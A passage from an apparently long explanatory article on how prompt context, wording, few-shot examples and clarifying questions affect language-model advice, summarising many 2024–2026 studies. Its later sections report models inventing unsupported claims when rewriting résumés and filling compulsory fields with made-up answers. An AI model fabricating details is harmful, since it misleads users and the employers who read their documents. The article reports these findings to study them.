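Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, come closer to measuring how much context improves any one model's answers, which the comparisons between models don't measure. They wrote 30 requests for advice on subjects such as careers, money, health and relationships, and paired them with ten invented people. Five models answered each request with and without a short summary of the person's age, situation, roles and health.

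With the summary, the average usefulness of the advice rose in all five models, by 0.2 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Harmful advice also became less common in all five, falling from 19% to 13% in Llama 3.3 70B, for example.

But the summary also led the models to make things up more often. The share of answers containing invented information rose from at most 1% without the summary to between 3.7% and 11.7% with it, depending on the model. With the summary, the models also mentioned fewer of the relevant facts that were still missing. Litvak and Liu suggest that a model given a few personal facts may behave as if it knew the person well and fill in the rest. Adding a list of kinds of information, with the missing ones marked as unknown, reduced the rate of invention to between 1.7% and 4.0%. The list also lowered usefulness slightly at first, because the models asked more questions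 before giving advice.

GPT-5.2 scored the answers, and a model judge may score an answer higher simply for mentioning the person's circumstances. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports less favourable results. Judges preferred the answer written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons when they couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8% when they could.

Length may explain some of this, because most of the models wrote shorter answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened their answers more did worse. Profiles also helped less when the conversation had already revealed what the user needed. Litvak and Liu, by contrast, tested decisions in which an unstated fact could make ordinary advice unsafe. The two results are compatible if personal facts help mainly when they would change the right answer.

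### Irrelevant facts

*When More Data Is Not Enough* (Askour and Merimi, 2026) tested whether the relevance of added information matters, apart from its quantity. The researchers gave a furniture retailer's recommendation system every possible combination of five pieces of information about the retailer's situation. Relevant pieces made the recommendations more appropriate, while irrelevant ones made them less appropriate and less consistent. The result may not apply elsewhere, because the experiment used only one customer request and one main model, and the information came from the retailer instead of the customer.

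Personal facts can cause the same problem. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered plain finance questions with access to a user's profile and history. When asked for a definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the user's inheritance, the death of a grandparent and the user's anxiety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned an internship and a tight budget when explaining why money now is worth more than the same sum later. Such facts could matter a great deal if the user asked how to invest the inheritance, but they are unnecessary in a definition.

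### Requirements a model meets without being told

Instructions about the answer, such as its format or what it should mention, can also be unnecessary. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated some of the requirements and omitted others, then checked whether three models' answers met each requirement.

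In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as putting a summary at the start, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Models can learn general layout habits in training, but a condition that matters only to some users is harder to guess.

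Developers often write prompts that ask for what a model would do anyway. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told to. Relying on these defaults is risky for anyone who uses the same prompt for months, because a model update can change them. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. Large drops like this were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

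### Too many instructions

Models also meet a smaller share of the requirements when a prompt states many of them. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also missed others that had no obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

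A crowded prompt can still be better than one that omits something important. Leaving a requirement out lowered the chance that a model would meet it by 22.6 points on average, while crowding lowered it by 14 points for GPT-4o and 19 for Llama. The best approach is to choose which requirements to state. Yang and colleagues used software to search for the ones most worth stating to Llama. The resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter, and the share of the full set of requirements that the model met rose by 3.8 percentage points. The software dropped 77% of the format requirements, compared with about 53% of requirements overall.

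Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, found a similar limit when 20 open models filled gaps in stories and news articles. The researchers wrote prompts at five levels of detail, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Only the text with the gap | 3.70 |
| One general instruction | 3.76 |
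| A paragraph describing several parts of the task | 3.80 |
| A list of explicit steps | 3.78 |
| The list plus worked examples | 3.64 |

The gains levelled off after the third prompt, and ratings fell at the last prompt in 18 of the 20 models. The steepest fall was in one small model, from 3.32 to 2.33. This is only moderate evidence against detail, because the last prompt also introduced examples, which may have caused the fall. The earlier differences are small, at most a tenth of a point.

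The value of detail also depends on the task. Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, had a model make 30 detailed problems progressively vaguer. Detailed wording raised accuracy from 45% to 92% in mathematics and from 50% to 86% in logic puzzles. In decision-making problems, accuracy was 52% with vague wording, 55% with moderate detail and 54% with full detail. There were only six problems of each type, and nobody checked them by hand. A decision may also have several defensible answers, and a test with one correct answer would mark the others wrong. The decision-making result is therefore too weak to be a reason against adding detail to requests for advice.

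### Adding detail to the interview question

The findings can guide what to add to "How should I prepare for a job interview?" The pharmacy technician could add each kind of detail in turn:

| Kind of detail | Added words |
|---|---|
| Scope | "It's for a hospital pharmacy technician post, and it's in three days." |
| Precise terms | "It's a competency-based interview, and I go blank when they ask about dispensing errors." |
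| Preferences | "Give me a plan for each evening, in under 200 words." |

Scope should come first, because the occupation and the deadline can't be inferred from the original question, and without them the model has to guess or write for everyone. Removing scope also consistently lowered scores in the experiments on research questions, although those questions were about published evidence rather than personal advice.

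Precise terms have about equally strong support. "Competency-based" indicates that the interviewers will ask for examples of past behaviour, and "dispensing errors" is narrower than "mistakes". An applicant who doesn't know the right terms could copy them from the advert or the invitation. The admission about going blank is a personal fact that should change the advice, the kind that helped in Litvak and Liu's test.

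The evidence for adding preferences is weaker. A model will probably organise its advice sensibly without being told to, so asking for clear headings adds little. A 200-word limit is more useful if the technician has only a few minutes to read, because the model doesn't have that information. A conditional request, such as "if I'm likely to face a written test, tell me how to practise for it", is also worth including, since models often miss such requirements.

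The technician can leave out age, hobbies and family circumstances unless one of them affects the preparation. A night shift before the interview is worth including because it removes an evening from the plan.

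## Experiments on prompt wording and few-shot examples

The details that the pharmacy technician adds give the model information it didn't have. Other changes to a prompt, such as asking for several answers, giving the model a role, telling it to avoid clichés or showing it sample answers, add no facts about the asker. In experiments, such changes often made answers more varied or changed their style and length. They can't make an answer fit a person the model has no information about, and a prompt that demands details without supplying them can result in invented ones.

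### Verbalized Sampling

The best-known of these methods is Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the effects of typicality bias. It has three steps:

1. The prompt asks for several answers, often five, and for the probability of each.
2. The model writes all the answers in one reply, with a number beside each.
3. The user or a program keeps the whole set, or picks one answer at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

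The prompt can also restrict the model to answers with a probability below, say, 10%. Lowering this limit made the answers more varied.

The idea is that a model trained to give typical replies will answer a request for one joke with a typical joke, but will answer a request for a range of jokes with varied ones, because that is the typical reply to such a request. The probabilities the model states for the jokes are text it writes, not the probabilities the software uses to pick words, and they can be wrong.

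Zhang and colleagues compared Verbalized Sampling with asking once in each new conversation, asking for a list, and asking repeatedly for another answer in the same conversation. For poems, stories and jokes, each method produced 30 answers to each of 100 prompts. Verbalized Sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as asking once per conversation on a diversity measure based on embedding similarity, and it also scored higher than the other two methods.

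People noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Asking for a list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

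Zhang and colleagues also used each method to write 1,000 mathematics questions, then trained small models on them. The models' average accuracy was 30.6% with questions from asking once, 33.2% from asking again, 34.3% from lists and 36.1% from Verbalized Sampling. More varied questions therefore seem to have been more useful, and a plain list gave about two thirds of the improvement over asking once that Verbalized Sampling did.

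A judging model gave somewhat lower quality scores to writing from both the list and the basic version of Verbalized Sampling, although the drop was smaller in larger models. Two longer versions raised quality in larger models. In one, the model reasons step by step before giving its answers, and in the other it gives several batches over a conversation. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

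### How much of the lost variety came back

Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling at different stages of training by having checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After direct preference optimisation, the score was 10.8% when the researchers asked once, or 23.8% of the base model's diversity. With Verbalized Sampling, it was about 30%, or 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

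This result comes from one model and one task, and it doesn't show that the model recovered the poems it had lost, because the poems in a list can vary in ways that the base model's poems did not. A test with a known target supports that idea better. When Claude Sonnet 4 estimated the probability of each American state as an answer to a request to name one, its average estimates were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

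### Later tests against a plain list

Two later studies found little or no benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that simply asked for all the answers to a question. With instructions in the user's message, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers to a set of simple questions when the prompt didn't ask for probabilities and 87.2% when it did. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

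The placement of the instructions seems to have mattered more. GPT-4o's coverage was only 76% to 78%, with or without probabilities, when they were in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer sets before the user's message). The original version of Verbalized Sampling uses the system prompt.

In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and collected up to 512 answers to each prompt. They counted only answers whose quality score was at least 95% of the model's average for the plain prompt. Asking for a plain list often produced more variety than Verbalized Sampling or any other existing method they tried. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the list length and collected far more answers.

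These results support asking for several different answers, but it is unclear whether including the probabilities helps, so someone typing into a chat window can leave them out.

### Choosing from the list

A list can also make advice more specific, because the asker can choose from it. In the earlier example with three groups of applicants, a reply containing all three tailored answers would give everyone a 9 instead of the general answer's 6, minus something for the trouble of reading the other two. This works only if the list covers the asker's situation, and a list of five interview plans may well include nothing for a pharmacy technician.

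For more varied answers, it is better to pick from the model's options with a random number generator or a die than to let the model choose. In Geng and colleagues' own method, the model names a series of decisions that shape the answer, such as the setting and narrator of a story. For each decision the model lists options, a random number generator picks one, and the model takes that choice into account when it lists options for the next decision. With 128 answers per prompt from Opus 4.8, this gave the equivalent of 10.6 distinct answers to open-ended questions. When the model was told to choose at random from its own options, the figure fell to 5.3, because it tended to pick options near the middle of the list.

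The method also needs fewer answers to reach the same variety. About 55 of its answers were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from Verbalized Sampling.

Stated probabilities may be more useful for predicting how a group of people would answer. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with human participants in psychology experiments. In text experiments, the model's estimate of the spread of human answers was typically off by 0.11, while the spread of its own answers over ten runs was off by 0.29, where 0 is a perfect match. Some of the gap arises because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a spread.

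### Five ways to reword a request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request for a single answer also helps. They used 15 models, 12 topics and 50 answers from each model to each prompt. The plain prompt was "Write a metaphor about" followed by the topic, and the five alternatives did the following:

- added the word "creative"
- asked for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
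- asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- gave the model the role of a poet known for startling images
- told the model to consider what most language models would write, then do something else

Each alternative beat the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and diversity measures. The poet prompt had the largest effect. Effective rank, a diversity measure that is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary, rose from 17 to 29 on average within a single model, and from 44 to 120 when all the models' answers were pooled. Longer answers can't explain this, since the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

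More varied embeddings could reflect only more varied wording, so Claude Fable 5 also sorted a sample of the answers by their main idea. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% or 35% with the two strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but chance could easily explain a rise of that size.

The count of ideas may have missed some variety. An idea counted only if at least 10 of the 100 sampled answers shared it, and the proportion of unclassified answers roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might contain new but rare ideas, or they might be too muddled to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so their results don't show which. The rewordings did clearly make the favourite idea less dominant.

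Changing the reply format can instead make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used 31 short requests, such as "Name a color", and changed only the instruction about the form of the reply. The models' answers varied less when they had to use a structured format, such as one meant for a computer program to read, than when they replied with a single word in ordinary chat.

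### Whether prompting can repair the loss

Karouzos and colleagues, who traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3's training, argue that prompting alone can't repair it. The Tülu result supports this if repair means returning to the base model's level, since Verbalized Sampling left a third of the diversity missing. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) also supports it, finding that restoring some of the base model's original layers in a tuned model increased diversity even when both versions received the same Verbalized Sampling prompt.

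Prompting also works unevenly. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models and found that methods applied without retraining had limited effects, depended heavily on the model, and often made the analogies worse. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas still resembled one another.

But a model's usual answers are a poor guide to what it can produce. Across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, Geng and colleagues found that models that were better at following instructions gave less varied answers to plain chat requests, but more varied answers with the random choices described above. A model that rarely gives an unusual answer unprompted may still be able to list it. Karouzos and colleagues are therefore right that training determines what most people get, because most people send a plain request. But users who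 ask for alternatives can recover a good deal of the variety.

Asking for a list may give each user varied ideas, but if a hundred people ask for five ideas each, their lists may be much the same.

### Personas

Giving the model a different persona in each conversation is one way to make the lists differ. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and ran 99 sessions with GPT-4o under each of three conditions. The conditions were no persona; a creative fitness entrepreneur, such as the founder of a sportswear brand; and an ordinary person drawn at random from a large collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

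A model labelled each idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. The 990 ideas from each group covered this many:

| Source of ideas | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| People | 208 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 89 |
| GPT-4o with creative personas | 164 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 208 |

Deng and colleagues expected the ordinary personas to do better than well-known innovators, because the innovators tend to appear together in the training text and so lead the model to similar ideas. The advantage was smaller in GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model.

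Without a persona, the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated itself more than GPT-4o. In groups of ten sessions, GPT-4o's first ideas covered an average of 8.7 categories and GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 4.2, compared with 14.3 for people. Since every idea has three labels, ten identical ideas would cover 3 categories.

With a persona, each idea in a session was more similar to the ones before it, because the persona kept influencing the model. To counter this, Deng and colleagues had the model write ten short titles, revise them to differ more from one another, and then expand them. Ordinary personas combined with this procedure produced a more diverse set of ideas than people did.

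The variety comes from using many personas. If every applicant told the model to answer as the same retired politician, the answers could still be alike. A persona also does little to tailor advice unless it includes a fact about the person asking. "Answer as someone who interviews hospital pharmacy technicians" would probably help the technician, but mainly because it names the job.

### Showing the level of detail

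Style instructions leave a lot to interpretation. Asking for no clichés made metaphors more varied in Schaeffer and colleagues' test, but a similar instruction made story openings more repetitive in another study described earlier. "Be specific" is even vaguer, because it could mean adding figures, examples or deadlines.

Few-shot examples, the sample requests and answers in a prompt, can show what the user means. A language model continues the text it receives, so after two short, concrete answers, the third is more likely to be short and concrete. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so the effect ends when they are no longer in the conversation.

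*LittleLearner* (2026) isolated the effect of style by giving a small model the same sample arithmetic questions with solutions written in different ways, from bare equations to full sentences. The model made its own solutions longer or shorter to match. Compared with no examples, full-sentence solutions improved its accuracy and every other style lowered it. Examples can therefore control length without improving the content, and very terse ones can make it worse.

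Personal style is harder to convey. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), models wrote texts from a summary, with either five samples of the author's writing or none. The samples came from 400 ordinary writers of emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts. A separate classifier, about 91% accurate on human blogs, then predicted whether the same person had written the model's text and the author's original. With five samples, the share of GPT-4o's texts attributed to the author rose from 85% to 96% for emails, but only from 8% to 19% for blog posts.

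### How many examples, and which ones

Controlled tests have used from one example to several dozen. Wang and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 writing samples and found that adding more made little difference. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) tested a small model that was meant to give feedback encouraging students to create something. With one example, the model mostly analysed or evaluated their work instead, but it came closer to the intended style as the number of examples grew.

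More examples help when the model has to work out a hidden rule. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave three recent models 0, 2, 8 or 32 examples of a puzzle about the arrangement of fruit names. With 32 examples, GPT-6.1 Terra got more than 80% right. A preferred level of detail is much easier to pick up than such a rule, so two to five examples are a reasonable start when asking for advice.

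Few-shot examples should differ from one another. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on harder tasks, a varied set worked better than the examples most similar to the question, which tended to repeat the same information. Wang and colleagues found that samples on the same topic as the new text made the author of an email harder to identify, although they had expected such samples to help. A classifier's top five guesses included the true author 36% of the time, compared with 69% when the samples were random. A separate measure of style barely changed, so the samples may have affected the choice of content more than the style.

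A model may copy an example's content as well as its form. This is a particular risk with advice, where a vivid detail in the sample can look like part of the pattern. If a sample answer mentions a dispensing error, the model might suggest that an applicant for bar work mention one too. Such copying is easier to spot when the samples are on subjects far from the real request.

### A few-shot prompt for the interview question

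Here is a prompt, written for illustration, that adds no facts about the asker:

> Here are two pieces of advice at the level of detail I want.
>
> For someone taking over an allotment in March: "Clear one bed this weekend, about two metres by one, and leave the rest under cardboard. Plant early potatoes 12 cm deep and 30 cm apart. Don't buy a greenhouse until you've seen where the shade falls in June."
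>
> For someone giving a first talk to a local history society: "Write your last sentence first and learn it by heart. Practise aloud with a timer, then cut a fifth. Email the organiser tonight to check that your laptop fits the projector."
>
> Write advice like this for someone preparing for a job interview. Copy the style but not the subjects. If the advice depends on something I haven't told you, name the missing fact in brackets instead of guessing it.

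The samples share a level of detail but not a subject. Both give actions that someone could finish in a day or two, with a quantity or a time where it matters. A good reply might read:

> Tonight, write down one mistake you made or caught in (your last job), who you told and what changed afterwards. Say it aloud until it takes under ninety seconds. Tomorrow, find the skill (the advert) mentions most often and prepare one example of it.

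The examples made the advice more concrete than "research the company", but it would still suit most applicants. The brackets show the technician which facts to add, and with those facts the same prompt could produce something close to the pharmacy plan.

### When a model invents the detail

Without the instruction about brackets, the model might have invented details to fill the gaps. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) measured how often this happens in a related task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten fictional résumés to suit job adverts, and another model checked the results against the originals. Of 60 rewrites, 96.7% contained at least one claim the original didn't support, and the average was 6.8 such claims per résumé. Some rewrites gave the candidate an invented name.

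Strict instructions to add nothing cut the average to 0.9, but half of the rewrites still contained an unsupported claim. The newer Claude Fable 5, tested on 20 rewrites without those instructions, invented something in 90% of them. In a manual check of 20 résumés, the checking model was right about 18, so the exact rates are uncertain, but errors at that rate couldn't explain the result.

Details from elsewhere in the prompt also ended up in the résumés. Each advert contained a requirement that the candidate's résumé gave no sign of meeting. The model claimed that the candidate met it in about 47% of rewrites without the strict instructions and 5% of rewrites with them.

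Unsupported claims can make an answer look better. The judging model rated the résumés with more unsupported claims as a closer match to the job adverts, at 4.88 out of 5 compared with 4.55 for those rewritten under stricter instructions. The stricter rewrites kept just as many of the candidate's real qualifications.

Requiring an answer can have the same effect as asking for improvement. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models a social media post with a count of replies but none of their text, then asked about the mood of the replies. GPT-5.5 invented a mood in 2% of trials when it answered in ordinary prose, and in every trial when it had to fill in a form with a compulsory mood field. Adding "insufficient evidence" as an option reduced the rate to zero.

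That option didn't help every model. All nine open-weight models in the test still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Most of these models had also invented a mood in prose, so the form only partly explains the invented answers.

Models don't always invent missing facts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models about facts that a text didn't contain and found no invented answers in 5,760 replies. "The text doesn't mention it" is an obvious answer to such a question, whereas returning a résumé with nothing added can look like a failure to improve it. The risk of invention therefore depends a lot on the request. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found the same in programming, where the prompt explained 34% of the variation in whether models made things up and the choice of model explained 15%. Prompts that presented the task as settled, routine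 work led to the most invention.

A vaguer answer is sometimes more accurate. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) replaced uncertain claims in long answers with more general ones, which improved reliability but reduced detail. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found the same trade-off on short factual questions.

For the interview, the most dangerous request is one for facts about the technician's own past, such as "Give me three strong examples of errors I've handled." The model has no such examples, and the prompt doesn't allow it to give fewer than three. As advised earlier, the technician should start from a real error, and should also tell the model to add nothing to it. The technician should then check every claim, since an interviewer may ask about any of them.

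## Studies of clarifying questions and follow-ups

A model that lacks a fact about the user can ask for it instead of guessing. Models rarely do this by default, though training can make them ask more often. Users can also add the missing fact in a follow-up message, but models often use facts less well when users spread them over several messages than when users give them all at once.

### When a question is worth asking

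In the earlier example with three groups of applicants, the general answer scores 6 and the right tailored answer scores 9, so asking which post the user wants adds at most 3 points. The benefit is smaller if the model already has a good guess. If the pharmacy post is 80% likely, guessing scores 9 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 7.8 on average, so asking adds at most 1.2 points. A question whose answer wouldn't change the advice adds nothing and still takes the user's time.

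Some users won't reply to a clarifying question. If a quarter of users see only the question and leave with nothing, the average score is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 before any deduction for asking, slightly above the 6 for a general answer. If the model gives the general answer first and then asks, those who leave still get 6, and the average rises to 8.25. However, this makes the first reply longer and may influence the later answer.

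### Why training discourages questions

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, sort replies to under-specified requests by strategy. Their example is someone who asks whether an outfit is appropriate for an event:

| Strategy | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Says that an AI model cannot answer |
| Respond directly | Says yes |
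| Hedge | Discusses dress codes, fabrics, colours and other factors |
| Clarify, with up to three questions | Asks what the person is wearing and what the dress code is |
| Interrogate, with more than three | Asks about height, trousers, favourite colour and so on |

GPT-4, a leading model at the time, mostly responded directly or hedged. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that this comes from raters judging single replies. A rater who sees only the first reply to the interview question might give a clarifying question 1 point, because it contains no advice, and the general answer 6. The rater never sees the 9-point answer the question would have led to.

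### Noticing a gap without asking

Models sometimes detect that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version.

When asked only to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked to answer the same questions, they nearly always gave an answer. Even the Claude models, which asked the most clarifying questions, included one in at most about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions.

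The contrast probably exaggerates how much ambiguity the models had noticed. Most were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, and a model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones. The researchers also asked for a direct answer in the second test, which may have discouraged the models from asking questions. The models were old by 2026 standards, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1.

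Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but their clarifying questions even rarer. A passage that answers one version of a user's question may make the question look complete.

In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) gave models documents and told them to say when they needed more information from the user. Even with that instruction, the models tended to pick a plausible interpretation of an under-specified question and answer that.

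### Research agents that ask or assume

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* also recorded what research agents did about the details that the team had removed from questions. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the replies into three groups, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 192. With scope, precise terms and preferences all removed, the results on two of the benchmarks were:

| Agent and benchmark | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
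|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4, ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |

When only the scope was missing, no agent asked for clarification in more than 1.7% of runs on any benchmark, even though its absence often seriously harmed the answer.

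In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. The agents themselves chose when to state an assumption, so this doesn't show that stating one makes an answer worse. The team suggests that agents may overlook mild gaps, which are easy to fill correctly, and mention the serious ones.

Suppose a mild gap lowers an answer's score by 0.1 points, a serious gap lowers it by 0.4, and stating an assumption recovers 0.05. If an agent states assumptions only for serious gaps, answers with stated assumptions lose 0.35 points and the others lose 0.1, even though stating the assumptions helped. A fair test would give agents the same questions and randomly choose which agents must state their assumptions.

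The scores also don't measure how stating an assumption helps users correct it. For example, a pharmacy technician who reads "I've assumed this is an office job" can correct the mistake at once.

### Training that counts the next answer

If judging single replies discourages questions, one remedy is to judge what happens afterwards. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, did this with simulated users:

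1. Several users ask the same factual question, each with a particular answer in mind.
2. The model asks a clarifying question, each user replies, and the model answers each of them.
3. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored in the same way.
4. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model towards the higher-scoring option, with ties going to the direct answer.

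If three users each mean a different film version of *Annie*, one direct answer can satisfy only one of them, while a good clarifying question can satisfy all three. If they all mean the same version, a correct direct answer satisfies as many users as the question does, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie.

The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows. The score, called F1, rewards a model for covering the answers users wanted without adding wrong ones:

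| Training | Average replies per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on ratings of single replies | 2 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, then trained on the next answer | 2 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the next answer | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Training on the next answer produced better questions, but training on ratings of single replies didn't help this model. Teaching a model when to ask was harder. A Llama 2 model trained to decide when to ask matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. It was somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly.

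Some of the gain may come from hints in the simulated users' replies. These users knew the answer they wanted, and although Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, a reply could still narrow the possibilities. Always asking a clarifying question also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9.

### Rewarding a longer conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to writing, programming and mathematics. For each possible reply, their method simulates the next few turns and calculates

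reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + experience rating

The middle term penalises long conversations. λ sets how quickly this penalty grows, and the penalty can't exceed 1. A judging model gives the experience rating. The reply's reward is the average over the simulated conversations, so a question gets a high reward only if it leads to a better result without too much extra text.

The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simulated users. One had no special instructions, one had a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and one had the new training:

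| Task | Ordinary model | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Both changes helped, and the training helped more. But the trained model also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o.

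Based on these rates, GPT-4o makes the right choice more often if fewer than about 38% of users' questions are ambiguous, and the trained model does if more are. This comparison treats a needless clarifying question and a missed one as equally bad, but failing to ask about a recent operation, for example, could do much more harm than asking unnecessarily.

### Telling a model to ask first

A model can interview a user on request without any new training. Herlihy and colleagues found that a fixed prompt about clarifying improved simulated recommendations when requests were under-specified and made less difference as requests became more complete. Such a prompt also brought modest gains in the table above.

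Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of the three versions of Llama. Those who used the trained model finished 10.4% faster than those with the ordinary model and 15.6% faster than those with the model prompted to ask questions. Prompting alone therefore made the work take about 6% longer than with the ordinary model. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over".

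One participant said the trained model, too, asked for information they had already given. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show how many would have given up when faced with questions.

A useful request for an interview would limit the number of questions and say what they are for:

> Before you give advice, ask me up to three questions whose answers would change it. Don't ask about anything I've already told you. If you have enough information, just answer.

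This wording is untested, but it targets the faults the studies found. The limit of three comes from the distinction Herlihy and colleagues draw between clarifying and interrogating. Asking before giving advice also avoids an early draft built on wrong assumptions.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measures what happens when users reveal their requirements gradually. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into separate facts. In one problem, a simulated user asks how long a boy will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages how many snowballs the boy makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

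Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were an average of 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete in one. Rewording explains little of this drop, since models kept about 95% of their original scores when they received the separate facts as a list in one message.

The researchers also tested whether reminders help, using four of the tasks:

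| How the facts arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of facts in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new fact per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new fact per message, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new fact per message, with earlier facts repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the list, although both contain the same facts. The main difference is that the recap comes after a conversation, which suggests that earlier replies can still make answers worse after the user has stated everything clearly.

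The researchers identify several likely causes. Models attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer instead of starting over. They also give less attention to messages in the middle of the conversation. Long replies make the problem worse because they contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user asked for.

Most of the decline was in reliability. Over ten runs of the same task, a model's score in its best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Lowering the temperature barely helped, because one different word early on can change everything that follows.

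The loss appeared even when the researchers spread the facts over only two messages. But the users were simulated and all the main tasks were analytical, such as writing code or summarising documents, so the size of the loss may be quite different for personal advice.

### Newer replications

Later studies mostly found smaller losses. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer models on conversations in which the user added details twice after the first message. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

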